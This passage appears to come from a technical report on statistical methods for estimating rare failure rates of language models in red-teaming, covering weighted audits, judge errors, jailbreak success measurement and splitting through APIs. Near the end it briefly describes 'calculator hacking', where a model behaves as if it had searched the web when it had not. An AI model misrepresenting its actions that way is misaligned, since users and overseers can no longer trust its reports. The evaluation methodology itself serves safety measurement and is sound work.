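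All these intervals assume that the team fixes the number of reviews in advance. If it checks the results as they arrive and stops when the interval looks narrow enough, it will tend to stop after a lucky run of harmless inputs. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) solves this problem for accountants who use AI scores to choose which transactions to check. For each possible value of the error rate, a hypothetical gambler starts with $1 and bets against that value, at odds that would be fair if it were correct. The gambler who bets against the true value has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. The interval keeps every value against which the gambler has not reached $20, so it stays valid however often the accountants look. The method allows scores of any quality and any sampling rule that gives every remaining transaction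 some chance of selection.

*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tests a related method with language models as judges. In one simulation, all the judges failed together on about 8% of the items. The intervals were still valid because they relied on the random human audits, not on the judges' accuracy.

### Using the scores as predictions

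So far, the proxy has only helped to choose which inputs to review. Its scores can also fill in for the missing verdicts. Let m(x) be a prediction of f(x). The difference estimator is

estimate = average of m(x) over the whole pool + average of [f(x) − m(x)] over a random reviewed sample.

The second term estimates how far off the predictions are on average, and adding it removes their bias. This formula became popular in machine learning in 2023 under the name prediction-powered inference. Mozer (2026) points out in *PPI is the Difference Estimator* that survey statisticians published the same estimator in 1976. A later version, PPI++, multiplies the predictions by a constant chosen to minimise the variance, which also matches an older survey sampling method.

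For rare failures, the predictions themselves add little. If the team in the running example reviews a plain random sample of 4,156 inputs and uses the proxy's flags as predictions (1 for flagged, 0 for rejected), the standard error rises from 68 without predictions to about 215. It rises because the proxy flags 1,996 harmless inputs, and the team has to estimate the effect of those errors from a small sample. Multiplying the predictions by the best constant, about 0.07, lowers the standard error to 66.

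The gain is small because the predictions correlate only weakly with the truth. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a formula for the correlation between a yes-or-no prediction and the truth, based on the failure rate, the recall and the specificity. Here the squared correlation is 0.06, so even with the best constant the predictions remove only 6% of the variance.

A team can combine predictions with unequal chances of review by dividing each difference by r(x):

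estimate = (1/N) × [sum of m(x) over the pool + sum of (f(x) − m(x))/r(x) over the reviewed inputs],

where N is the size of the pool. *Direct domain estimation via regression-tree-assisted estimators in the production of official statistics* (2026) notes that this is unbiased for predictions of any quality, provided that they do not depend on the reviewed sample. With the best split in the running example and well-calibrated predictions (7.4% for flagged inputs and 0.04% for the others), the standard error falls only from 37.2 to 37.0. For rare failures, nearly all of the benefit comes from choosing what to review.

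Predictions are more useful for qualities that are common and easier to predict. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, considers studies in which a language model rates every item and experts rate some of them. The combined estimator is doubly robust, which means it is valid if either the predictions or the review probabilities are correct. The researcher sets the review probabilities, so the estimator is valid even if the predictions are wrong. If ρ is the correlation between the model's ratings and the experts', the study needs at least (1 − ρ²) times as many expert ratings as it would without the model. With ρ² = 0.7, 65 expert ratings and 2,000 model ratings are as informative as 200 expert ratings alone. In the running example, ρ² is 0.06, so a team would need at least 188 expert ratings to match those 200.

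Kim also calculates that, with two groups of items, sending experts more of the items that the model rates badly reduces the number of expert ratings by up to 12.9%. The reduction is much larger in the running example because failures are so unevenly distributed. Plain sampling would need about 12,600 reviews to match the best split's 4,156.

Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2025), in *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, tested a similar method on politeness, attitudes to global warming and political bias. They had a language model label each text and report its confidence, then made the chance of human review proportional to the square root of the expected squared error. This reduced the number of human labels needed by over 25% in each setting. When they estimated how hedging affects politeness, using the model's labels increased the effective number of human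 labels by 30%, but reduced it by 17% with uniform sampling and no tuning constant.

A team that compares two target models needs a separate correction for each. Mozer shows that with one pooled correction, the estimated difference between the models has a bias equal to the difference in the proxy's average error between them, and that more labels do not reduce this bias.

### Choosing each review in light of the last

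Active testing uses a smaller model to choose test questions one at a time, favouring those on which the target model is likely to do badly. Suppose a team plans M reviews from a pool of N inputs and chooses the m-th input with probability q from those that remain. Its result gets the weight

1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1].

If the choice is uniform, (N − m + 1)q is 1 and every weight is 1. Inputs that were more likely than average to be chosen get smaller weights. The average of the weighted results is unbiased even if q depends on earlier verdicts, so the proxy can keep learning during the test. In a delayed-acceptance chain, updating the proxy this way can bias the sample.

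In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025), the smaller model learned from a few labelled examples in its prompt and was not updated afterwards. Across four text-classification datasets, active testing lowered the squared error by a median of 32% compared with random sampling. The researchers could use a 7-billion-parameter model to choose test questions for a model ten times its size. They also estimated the size of the error from a single run, and their nominal 95% intervals contained the true error 88% of the time.

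The weights can become extreme when the smaller model misjudges what the target model finds hard. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, found that adapted versions of this method did no better than random sampling when models wrote out full answers. They instead had the smaller model answer each question ten times, grouped the questions by how much the ten answers varied in meaning, and sampled at random within each group. Every question in a group has the same weight, so one bad score cannot produce an extreme weight. This saved 22.9% of the labels on average.

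Extreme weights are even more dangerous when failures are rare. One failure with a 1 in 1,000 chance of review adds 999 to the variance, while the total variance for the best split in the running example is only 1,384. Setting a minimum chance of review prevents this, much as a minimum score does in delayed acceptance.

### Stopping partway through a review

A team can also save time by randomly stopping some reviews early. *Lazy ABC* (Prangle, 2014) develops this idea for approximate Bayesian computation, which simulates data under many settings of a model and keeps the settings whose data resemble the real observations. The method runs the first part of each simulation and uses it to set a probability of continuing, α. If a simulation continues and produces a match, the match counts as 1/α matches. On average, the result is the same as if every simulation had finished, provided that α is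 positive whenever a match is possible. In a study of spatial extremes, this made the computation about 3 times as efficient with 20 locations and 8 times with 35.

A red team could do this with an agent that works on each task for two hours. After ten minutes, a classifier scores the transcript. The team lets all the suspicious runs finish, along with a random tenth of the others, and counts each later failure in that tenth as ten failures. An unsuspicious run then takes 21 minutes on average instead of 120. If the team also selected the tasks at random, it multiplies the probability of selecting the task by the one-tenth probability of finishing the run, and weights each later failure in that tenth by the inverse of the product.

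Prangle shows that the best α is proportional to the square root of the ratio of the chance of a match to the expected remaining time, up to a maximum of 1. If two runs are equally likely to fail but one has four times as long to go, the team should let the longer one finish half as often. *Lazier ABC* (2015) notes that the target stays the same for any choice of first stage and α, so a poor classifier affects only the precision of the estimate.

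*Accelerating sequential Monte Carlo with surrogate likelihoods* lists lazy ABC among the methods related to delayed acceptance. The main difference is that lazy ABC corrects for its quick check with a weight instead of a second test.

### Daily measurement at Pinterest

Pinterest has used classifier-guided random sampling every day for over a year. Dobi and colleagues want to know what share of views goes to images that break a given policy. Each day they draw a sample in which an image's weight is

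number of views × (risk score + a small constant).

The constant ensures that images with very low scores can still be selected. New images without a score get a typical one, such as the day's median. The estimate is a ratio of two weighted totals, so it is consistent but not exactly unbiased.

In three policy areas, this sampling found 6 to 11 times as many violations as sampling by views alone, with the same number of labels. The company can also reuse each day's sample to estimate the rate by country, by the age of the content or by where on the site people saw it, without labelling anything new.

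Relying too heavily on the scores can widen the confidence interval. In a simulation, multiplying the views by the risk score narrowed the interval by about 46%. Using the square of the score narrowed it by roughly another 15%, but using the fourth power made it 2.9 times as wide as using the score itself, because a few low-scoring images received very large weights. Dobi and colleagues therefore recommend using the smallest power that finds enough violations.

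When Pinterest replaces its risk model, it runs the measurement with both the old and new scores and checks that the estimates agree within their error bars.

Typical settings use 10,000 to 100,000 labels per policy each day, many more than most red teams could manage. That is enough to detect weekly changes of 5% to 6.5% in the rate. A language model does most of the labelling, which makes these sample sizes possible, but the results also depend on that model's accuracy.

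### When the pool contains too few failures

Weighting can only find failures already in the pool. If the failure rate is one in a million, a pool of 100,000 inputs has a 90% chance of containing none, in which case even reviewing every input would give an estimate of zero.

A larger pool helps, but many inputs still need review. If the proxy has 80% recall and a 2% false positive rate, the best split between passed and rejected inputs takes about a third as many reviews as plain sampling, however rare the failures are. Estimating a failure rate of one in a million with a 10% relative standard error would still take about 32 million reviews. With perfect recall and the same false positive rate, it would take 2 million, because 2% of harmless inputs would still pass.

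Ranking the rejected inputs with a second classifier may not help much either. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) gave a model 5,694 prompts and sampled five responses to each. They ranked the prompts that had produced no failures by how likely each seemed to produce at least one failure in 150 further responses. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the top 10% contained 25% of the prompts that later failed, 2.5 times as many as a random tenth would. Such a ranking is useful for finding failures, but if a classifier ranked rejected inputs equally well, giving the top tenth the optimal share of an audit would reduce the variance of the audit's estimate by only about 4%, because three-quarters of the missed failures would be among the other inputs.

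For failures this rare, the team needs a method that generates new inputs closer and closer to failure. Splitting does this, and under the favourable conditions described earlier it would need only about 30,000 evaluations to reach the same precision.

An audit can still reveal common failures that the chains have missed, but it cannot confirm an estimate of one in a million. If 2,000 randomly chosen rejected inputs contain no failures, the failure rate among rejected inputs could be as high as 0.15%, or 1,500 times the estimate.

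## What if the costly review is itself wrong?

Delayed acceptance, splitting and weighted audits correct for the proxy's errors, but they assume the reviewer's verdict is correct. If reviewers sometimes mistake a harmless response for a failure, the corrected estimate includes those mistakes. When failures are rare, the mistakes can easily outnumber the real failures.

Suppose the true failure rate, θ, is 0.1%, and a reviewer recognises every failure but also calls 0.5% of harmless responses failures. The average reported rate is then

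0.1% + 0.5% × 99.9% ≈ 0.6%,

which is six times the true rate. More reviews only narrow the confidence interval around 0.6%. If developers then cut the true rate tenfold, to 0.01%, the reported rate falls only to 0.51%.

Missed failures do less damage. A reviewer who overlooks a tenth of the failures lowers the estimate by a tenth, however rare failures are.

If the reviewer makes false positives, correcting for the proxy can make the estimate worse. In the running example, 200 of 100,000 inputs are failures, and the proxy flags 160 of them along with 1,996 harmless inputs. The table shows the average results if the reviewer again has a false positive rate of 0.5%.

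| Method | Real failures counted | Harmless inputs counted as failures | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 200 | 499 | 0.70% |
| Review only flagged inputs | 160 | 10 | 0.17% |
| Review flagged inputs and audit 2,000 others | 200 | 499 | 0.70% |

The true rate is 0.20%, so the gate comes closest, but only because its two errors partly cancel. The audit of 2,000 rejected inputs finds about one real failure and ten false ones, and each counts as 49 in the estimate. Delayed acceptance has the same problem, and in the long run 71% of the "failures" it samples would be harmless.

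### How much the verdict depends on the judge

Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the criterion for a successful attack from the judge used in its place. The criterion might be an expert's ruling on whether a response breaks a company's policy. The judge is usually a language model or a trained classifier, and several studies from 2026 show how much the choice of judge matters.

Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three small open models with 50 harmful requests, or 150 cases per attack. For one attack, a fine-tuned classifier counted no successes, while a Qwen3 model following a written rubric counted 56. For another, the classifier counted 94 and Qwen3 counted 4, so neither judge is consistently stricter. Without human labels for each response, the study cannot establish which judge was right. The judges also differed in how they chose among several responses to the same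 request, which may explain part of the gap.

*Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) reports that when three language models judged the same attack with the same instructions, the success rate ranged from 6% to 88%. The paper also tests a method in which a model is given only the response and guesses what request it answers. The method then checks whether the guess matches the real request better than decoys do. This reduced the range from 82 percentage points to 12, though it missed some successful attacks.

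A judge's accuracy can depend on the target model, as it did with the biology answers. In *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, Pal (2026) tested 12 models with 400 harmful requests each, in both plain and jailbreak form. One person rechecked about 80 responses per model. Agreement with the automated judge, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect and 0 is chance level), was 0.91 for the model with the lowest jailbreak success rate and 0.71 for the one with the highest. The correlation between agreement and attack success across models was −0.96.

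A judge with fixed error rates would show roughly the opposite pattern, because kappa tends to be low when one verdict is rare. The judge therefore probably made more errors on the weaker models, but we can't tell from kappa whether it overcounted or undercounted their failures. The figures for the strongest models are also sensitive to single disagreements. Eighty responses from such a model contain only about five successful attacks, so one disagreement lowers kappa by about 0.1.

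A grader can agree with a reference judge on most responses and still miss every failure. In *The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026), eight language models sorted four sets of 900 responses into refusals, evasions, compliance and gibberish. On one set, Llama-3.1-8B never chose "compliance", the label for a failure, while another grader chose it for 19.9% of responses. Llama still agreed with the reference judge on 78% of the set. But the judge labelled 71.6% of the responses as refusals, so a grader that labelled everything a refusal would have agreed almost as often.

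Of the 128 responses that the reference judge called compliant, Llama labelled 96 evasive and 32 refusals. Many of the attacks produced harmful answers in a style that the rubric associated with evasion, and the smaller graders seem to have responded to that style. Bin Safi recommends publishing how often each grader uses each label. A count of 180 evasions and no compliance is an obvious warning, and producing the count requires no human labels.

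### Correcting with known error rates

Epidemiologists have long estimated how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Their standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, applies the earlier formula for unchecked classifiers to the reviewer's own recall and false positive rate:

reported rate = recall × θ + false positive rate × (1 − θ).

Collecting the terms that contain θ gives

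reported rate = false positive rate + (recall − false positive rate) × θ,

and solving for θ gives the correction mentioned earlier for language-model judges, written with the false positive rate instead of specificity:

θ = (reported rate − false positive rate) ÷ (recall − false positive rate).

In the first example, this is (0.5995% − 0.5%) ÷ (100% − 0.5%) = 0.1%, which is correct.

The false positive rate is hard to measure precisely enough. Suppose the team gives the reviewer 1,000 responses that are known to be harmless, and the reviewer calls five of them failures. An exact 95% interval for the false positive rate runs from 0.16% to 1.16%. At the lower end, the corrected failure rate is 0.44%, and at the upper end it is negative.

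To learn the false positive rate precisely enough to estimate θ to within 10%, the team would need about 500,000 responses known to be harmless. With labels that reliable, it could estimate θ directly by plain sampling, using only about 100,000 of them. In general, when both rates are small and the false positive rate is larger than θ, learning the false positive rate this precisely takes more labels than measuring θ directly.

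Fiedler recommends checking the correction's denominator, Youden's J, before trusting the result. Dividing by a small J magnifies every error. For one judge that graded Gemma 3's biology answers, J was 0.09, so the correction would multiply errors by about 11. This check is useful when failures are common but not enough when they are rare. In the example above, J is 0.995, nearly perfect, and the correction is still unusable without an enormous calibration set.

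The true success rates behind Pal's results can depend heavily on the judge's false positive rate, which was not measured. Three of the 12 models had a measured success rate of 1.8% on plain harmful requests. If the judge had 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, the true rate would be about 0.9%. If its false positive rate were 1.8%, the true rate could be zero. The published false positive rate for this style of judge is about 12%, but it was measured on a different set of responses, and Pal expects easy refusals to cause fewer errors.

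Removing false positives is often better than estimating their number. In the running example, the audit design produces only about 180 positive verdicts, so a more reliable reviewer can recheck them all. Even if the second reviewer also has a 0.5% false positive rate, almost no false positives remain as long as its mistakes are unrelated to the first reviewer's. Rechecking only the positives cannot recover failures that the first reviewer missed, so the first reviewer becomes another gate. To correct for those misses, the team must also recheck a random sample of the negative verdicts, as in the two-stage designs described earlier.

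### Setting limits on the reviewer's errors

A team that doesn't know its reviewer's exact error rates may still be able to put limits on them. If the false positive rate is at most 0.5% and recall is at least 90%, a reported rate of 0.6% means θ is between 0.1% and 0.67%. The lower limit is zero if the false positive rate could be as high as the reported rate. Davis and colleagues derive limits of this kind for their own method.

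Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, use limits on the error rates to improve a single estimate. They combine a small set of responses that both a human and a judge have labelled with a much larger set that only the judge has labelled. Each response in the small set falls into one of four groups, with these probabilities:

| | Judge says failure | Judge says harmless |
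|---|---|---|
| Human says failure | θ × recall | θ × (1 − recall) |
| Human says harmless | (1 − θ) × false positive rate | (1 − θ) × (1 − false positive rate) |

Only the column totals are visible in the large set. The maximum likelihood estimates of θ, recall and the false positive rate are the values that make all the observed counts most probable. Shen and colleagues also require the judge's two error rates to lie within intervals calculated from the small set. They use 75% credible intervals, which are narrow enough to keep the estimate plausible when human labels are scarce.

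The method assumes that the human labels are correct, that both sets come from the same target model and distribution, and that the judge's errors are independent across responses. In tests on toxic comments and on unsafe answers from a language model, the constraints lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9%, roughly the same effect as adding 10% more human labels. Fitting separate error rates for different levels of judge confidence lowered the mean squared error by up to about 30%.

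However, the estimate is somewhat biased if the limits are wrong. Shen and colleagues analyse the simplest case, in which the team fixes both error rates in advance, and find that an error in the false positive rate biases the estimate (1 − θ)/θ times as much as an equal error in recall, or 999 times as much at θ = 0.1%. In the first example, assuming a false positive rate of 0.4% instead of 0.5% doubles the estimate to 0.2%, while assuming 90% recall instead of 100% raises it only to 0.11%.

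The constraints are also weak when the human labels contain no failures. At θ = 0.1%, this happens in 61% of samples of 500. If such a sample contains two false positives, the 75% intervals are about 0.24% to 1.0% for the false positive rate and 12.5% to 87.5% for recall. Given a reported rate of 0.6%, those intervals alone allow any θ from zero to about 3%. The recall interval comes entirely from the method's starting assumption, and it excludes the true value of 100%.

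### Calibrating the judge within groups

Like a proxy's recall, a judge's accuracy can change with the mix of inputs. Suppose a judge estimates that every response has a 10% chance of being a failure. Half the responses in its test set are in English, and 5% of those are failures. The rest are in other languages, and 15% of those are failures. The judge is calibrated on this test set, because 10% of the responses it scores at 10% are failures. But if 90% of real use is in English, the true failure rate is 6%, while the judge's average score is still 10%.

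Multicalibration requires the scores to be right within each group as well as overall. A multicalibrated judge would give 5% to the English responses and 15% to the others. Its average score in real use would be 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 15% = 6%, which is correct.

*Unbiased Prevalence Estimation with Multicalibrated LLMs* (Linder, Leeper and colleagues, 2026) shows that multicalibration is enough to give an unbiased estimate under covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes but the chance that an input with given features is a positive case does not. In the paper's simulation, the bias of standard methods grew as the mix changed, while that of a multicalibrated estimator stayed near zero. Multicalibration also substantially reduced bias in estimating employment across US states and in classifying political texts from four countries.

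The assumption is fairly plausible for a judge that reads responses, because the same text is equally harmful whichever model wrote it. Retraining the target model breaks the assumption for a proxy that reads only prompts, because the same prompt may no longer cause a failure.

*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) applies multicalibration to judges that choose the better of two answers. It defines groups that represent known biases and requires the judge's errors to average zero within each group at every level of confidence. On five benchmark datasets, this reduced the biases and made the judge more accurate.

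Both approaches need trusted labels from every important group, and Linder and colleagues stress that the calibration data should cover the features on which populations may differ. This is hard when failures are rare. At θ = 0.1%, collecting 100 real failures in each of 20 equally common groups by plain sampling would take about two million trusted labels. A new kind of attack may also belong to a group that nobody has defined.

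### When the proxy and the reviewer make the same mistakes

A team may use a small language model as the proxy and a larger one from the same family as the reviewer. If the two models were trained on similar data, they may miss the same failures, which would make the proxy look better than it is.

Suppose the reviewer in the running example produces no false positives but recognises only 160 of the 200 failures. The table compares a reviewer whose misses are unrelated to the proxy's with one that misses the same 40 failures as the proxy.

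| | Unrelated misses | Same misses |
|---|---|---|
| Failures confirmed among flagged inputs | 128 | 160 |
| Failures confirmed among rejected inputs | 32 | 0 |
| Apparent recall of the proxy | 80% | 100% |
| Estimated failure rate after reviewing everything | 0.16% | 0.16% |

The estimated failure rate is too low by the same amount in both cases. But in the second, even a complete audit of the rejected inputs finds no failures, so the team may conclude that the proxy is perfect and stop auditing.

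False positives shared by the reviewer and the proxy are also misleading. If the reviewer wrongly confirms 499 harmless inputs that the proxy flagged, about 31% of flagged inputs appear to be failures, when the true figure is 7.4%. These errors would also make a delayed-acceptance chain accept more candidates and seem more efficient.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) provides evidence that judges share errors. It compares four judges with human labels on responses from four target models under five attacks. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges for which figures are available were right 51% to 59% of the time. On responses that all the other judges got wrong, their accuracy fell to between 17% and 30%. If the errors were unrelated, accuracy would have stayed about the same. Some of the drop may come from mistakes in the human labels, because a wrong label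 makes every correct judge appear wrong on the same response.

The near-chance accuracy was measured on difficult cases, not ordinary responses. Human annotators labelled only the 6,642 responses that another automated judge had flagged, which removed most of the easy refusals. They rated 1,437 as harmful and 5,205 as harmless, so nearly four in five flags were wrong. (The paper attaches the percentages to the wrong groups, but its report that responses became fewer as harm ratings rose supports this reading.) A reviewer who sees only inputs that a proxy has passed faces a similar selection of difficult cases, so the team should measure the reviewer's error rates on those inputs as well as on ordinary ones.

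Asking several models, or the same model several times, doesn't solve the problem. If three judges all report failures in 5% of responses, they may all be right or all be making the same mistakes. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) shows that when judges' errors may be dependent, their reports can only give upper and lower limits on the true rate, and only if the team restricts the error rates it considers possible.

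Using one model in two roles creates a similar risk. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, the Qwen3 judge had also helped to construct two of the attacks. Qwen3 ranked one of these first, counting 79 successes out of 150, while the fine-tuned classifier counted 10. For the other, Qwen3 counted 31 successes and the classifier counted 69, so the study doesn't show that Qwen3 favoured attacks it had helped to make. Nguyen and colleagues recommend a separate final judge where possible.

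Searching for high scores makes false positives more common. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with a 1% false positive rate and 50 independent chances per request would wrongly report at least one success on 39.5% of requests. Splitting copies the highest-graded inputs repeatedly, so it may also concentrate on whatever the reviewer overrates.

### Where harm begins

Even careful people disagree about which responses are harmful. In Bin Safi's study, pairs of annotators gave the same label to 85% of one sample and 79% of another, each with about 40 responses. Most of the uncertainty was about evasive answers. When the reference judge labeled a response evasive, the human annotators agreed less than half the time.

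The written labelling rules can matter as much as the annotators. Some responses gave protective advice instead of what the attacker wanted, as when a request for ways to steal card details might get tips on keeping them safe. Counting these responses as evasions instead of refusals raised the share of non-refusals by 8.9 percentage points. Combined with two other labelling changes, it raised that share from 42% to 59%. The share labelled compliant stayed at about 22% throughout, so the measured failure rate would hardly have changed for a team that counts only compliance as failure.

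*A Coin Flip for Safety* scores responses from 1 to 5 and counts a 3, partial compliance, as harmful. Its annotators judged whether the target model was trying to comply, so malicious code counted as harmful even if it wouldn't run. A chemist who asks whether a synthesis route would work applies a different criterion and could report a much lower failure rate from the same responses.

Incoherent answers are another borderline case. The smallest model in Pal's study had a reported jailbreak success rate of 70.8%, but 31.1% of its responses were neither a clear refusal nor clear compliance. Subtracting all of those would lower the rate to 39.7%.

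Numerical scores also need a cut-off. Davis et al. and Nguyen et al. both counted scores above 0.5 as successes on StrongREJECT, a widely used rubric, though Davis et al. note that the original rubric has no threshold. Judges rate how specific and how convincing a response is, each from 1 to 5. A response rated 3 on both scales scores exactly 0.5 and doesn't count as a success, but raising either rating to 4 gives 0.625, which does. Judges are also instructed to choose the higher rating when unsure.

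If a team expects disagreement about the cut-off, it should sample with the broadest definition of failure it might need and have reviewers record a grade for each response. It can then estimate the failure rate under a narrower definition by multiplying the rate under the broadest one by the share of sampled failures that meet the narrower one.

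## Can the method be used on a frontier model?

Delayed acceptance needs nothing from the target model except its responses, so an evaluator can run it on a frontier model (one of the most capable available) through the same programming interface (API) that paying customers use. Some methods tried on smaller models require more access. Angell and colleagues, for example, need the target model's probability for every token of a response to compute their importance weights. The rest of the set-up is a harder problem, starting with the prompts.

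### Prompts a chain can move between

The Metropolis-Hastings ratio compares the probabilities of two inputs under p(x). If p(x) is the traffic of a real chat service, nobody can calculate how likely a user is to write a particular message. A team can still run a chain by proposing random draws from a log of past messages, because p(x) then cancels from the ratio. But the chain can only move between logged messages, not to new prompts close to a known failure, so it doesn't help with failures too rare to appear in the log. A weighted audit of the same log gives the failure rate directly.

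An attacking model often reasons at length before it writes a jailbreak, and many lines of reasoning can lead to the same prompt. The probability of the prompt is a sum over all of them, which has too many terms to compute. The team can avoid the sum by including the reasoning in x, so that the chain moves between whole transcripts. If the attacker also revises its prompts after seeing the target model's replies, x must include those replies too, and two target models will then face different prompts. If a person picks out the best prompts afterwards, nobody can reconstruct their probabilities.

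The table shows which sources of prompts allow small moves, and what remains of the Metropolis-Hastings ratio between two failures.

| Source of prompts | Small move | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Template with blanks | Refill one blank at random | 1 |
| Language model | Rewrite the prompt from a random point | Current length ÷ candidate's length |
| Program that runs on random numbers | Redraw some of the numbers | 1 |
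| Log of real messages | None | 1, for fresh draws |

Using the language model requires a correction because a short prompt has fewer places to cut. Each cut has probability 1/20 in a 20-token prompt and 1/40 in a 40-token one, so the chain proposes moves from the short prompt to the long one twice as often as it should. Multiplying the screening ratio by 1/2 for those moves, and by 2 for the reverse, compensates for this.

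A program that runs on random numbers is the most flexible source of prompts. If the same list of numbers always produces the same prompt, the list can serve as the chain's state, and the team doesn't have to calculate the prompt's probability. This works even for an attacking model that reasons before writing the prompt, as long as the team runs the model itself and controls its random choices. But a small change to an early number can change everything generated after it, so the prompt may change a lot.

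### Grades and random responses

Existing graders may be too coarse to supply the severity scores that splitting needs. The judge that Angell and colleagues used gives one of five scores from 0 to 1, and they counted 0.75 or more as harmful. That leaves only 0.25 and 0.5 as intermediate thresholds. For a failure rate of one in a million, the three factors would need a geometric mean of 1%. With 1,000 inputs per level, about ten would pass each threshold, and the relative standard error would be 54% even if every draw were independent. Six factors of 10% would lower this to 23% but would require five intermediate thresholds.

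Frontier models can also answer the same prompt differently each time. An evaluator who uses an API usually can't fix the random seed, but can include the response in the chain's state. Each step proposes a prompt, runs the target model on it once and reviews the result. If the proposal is rejected, the chain keeps the old prompt, response and verdict. The team never has to compute the response's probability, which cancels because the target model generated the response. In the long run, a prompt that fails 10% of the time appears ten times as often as an equally common one that fails 1% of the time, the same ratio in which users would encounter the two failures.

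Alternatively, the team can run each prompt several times and use the share of failures as an unbiased estimate of f(x). If two of 20 responses are failures, the chain uses 0.1 until it leaves that prompt, just as it would keep a noisy judge's score. The long-run proportions are the same as before, however rough the estimates are. Since each candidate takes 20 reviews, this version suits automatic graders better than experts.

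### Waiting for verdicts

Each chain has to wait for its last verdict before it can continue, so reviewers who work in batches slow down the whole run. In the earlier splitting example, 100 chains take nine steps at each new level, so reviewers receive nine batches of up to 100 responses per level. The 3,700 reviews take 28 batches in total, and if the reviewers return one batch a day, the run lasts more than five working weeks.

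Delayed acceptance shortens this a little, because a chain whose candidate fails the screen can propose another immediately. If 30% of candidates pass, a chain needs 2.7 reviews per level on average instead of nine. But the slowest of the 100 chains will usually need six or seven reviews, and the next level can't start until that chain has finished.

The team can also finish sooner by doing more reviews. If it keeps the top half of inputs at each level instead of the top tenth, each surviving input has to take only one step, so one batch completes the level. For a failure rate of one in 1,000, this takes about 5,500 reviews in 10 batches, compared with 2,800 reviews in 19 batches. But with so few steps, many inputs will be copies of one another, which makes the estimate less precise.

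### Splitting through an API

The closest demonstration on frontier models is in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026), which used a system called RARETRAP to apply splitting to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Anthropic and OpenAI now have newer, better models.

Eshra and colleagues generate each prompt with a program that draws 200 random numbers, converts them into 40 points in the space where a small language model represents its tokens, and picks the token nearest to each point. The result is a meaningless string of characters from several scripts. The small model, which they call a surrogate, only defines p(x). It does not predict failures or screen candidates, so the target model has to run on every prompt.

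A response counted as a failure when it reached a set length, usually 20,000 tokens. Failures of this kind are much easier to study than jailbreaks, because severity is just the response's length, which a program can measure instantly, and there are thousands of possible thresholds.

| Target model | Reasoning effort | Length that counts as failure | Estimated rate | Responses used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
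| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Medium | 6,000 tokens | 0.023% | 3,700 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | High | 20,000 tokens | 0.034% | 3,700 |
| GPT-5.4 | Extra high | 20,000 tokens | 1.3% | 1,900 |

For Sonnet at high effort, the thresholds rose from 878 tokens to 1,719, then 8,118, then 20,000. Plain sampling with 3,700 responses would have found about one failure. Splitting would have a relative standard error of about 17% to 34%, as in the earlier example. For GPT-5.4, splitting helped little. Plain sampling with 1,900 responses would have found about 25 failures, for a relative standard error of 20%, compared with about 12% to 25% for splitting.

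Testing through an API tests the model together with everything the provider has placed around it. A safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts to Sonnet. If the table counts these as prompts that did not cause a runaway response, the rate among prompts that reached the model is nearly four times the rate shown. In nearly every GPT-5.4 response that reached the token limit, hidden reasoning had used up all the tokens, so a reviewer looking for harmful answers would have seen only an empty reply.

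Eshra and colleagues checked the method against plain sampling on open models. In all four set-ups, the average of five splitting runs fell inside the 95% interval from plain sampling. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities these comparisons cover. They did not check the frontier estimates this way. Checking Sonnet's estimate of 0.034% to within 20% would take about 75,000 ordinary responses.

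Unlike the open models, the frontier models could also give different responses to the same prompt. The estimates for them still make sense as averages over prompts and responses. Each new level used 900 new responses for 1,000 states, so the 100 starting points kept their old responses, as the method requires.

In one test on Qwen3-14B, with prompts built from fewer random numbers, ties kept the threshold at 275 tokens for two levels in a row, and Eshra and colleagues reported no probability. Their program does not adjust for ties, which can also occur when several lists of numbers produce the same prompt.

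Eshra and colleagues report that changing p(x) by switching to a different small model shifted some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. For example, the 9-billion-parameter Nemotron model gave runaway responses to 54.5% of prompts built from its own token space, but to 0.93% of those built from Qwen3-0.6B's. Comparisons between models changed too. On prompts from Qwen3-0.6B, two recent models, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning and Qwen3.8-27B, had similar rates of extreme repetition, 5.7% and 5.0%. On prompts from another small model, the rates were 0.61% and 0.09%, a sevenfold difference. Eshra and colleagues therefore warn against reading any of these figures as rates in actual use.

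### How developers measure failure rates now

OpenAI instead starts with a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, cuts each one off after a user's message and has the new model write the next reply (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). The sample comes from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It leaves out temporary chats, enterprise accounts, API traffic and conversations with attached files.

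GPT-5 Thinking, an earlier OpenAI model, then grades every reply for each kind of misbehaviour. No proxy discards replies before grading, so there are no screened-out cases to audit. But any failure the grader misses still goes uncounted.

After release, Williams and colleagues measure the same rates in real traffic. Their forecasts for three models were mostly within a factor of two to five of the measured rates. The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched the web. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later measured 35.2. They attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real service, such as how tools behave. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were more accurate in 11 of 20 categories than assuming the previous model's rates would continue, and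 in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more.

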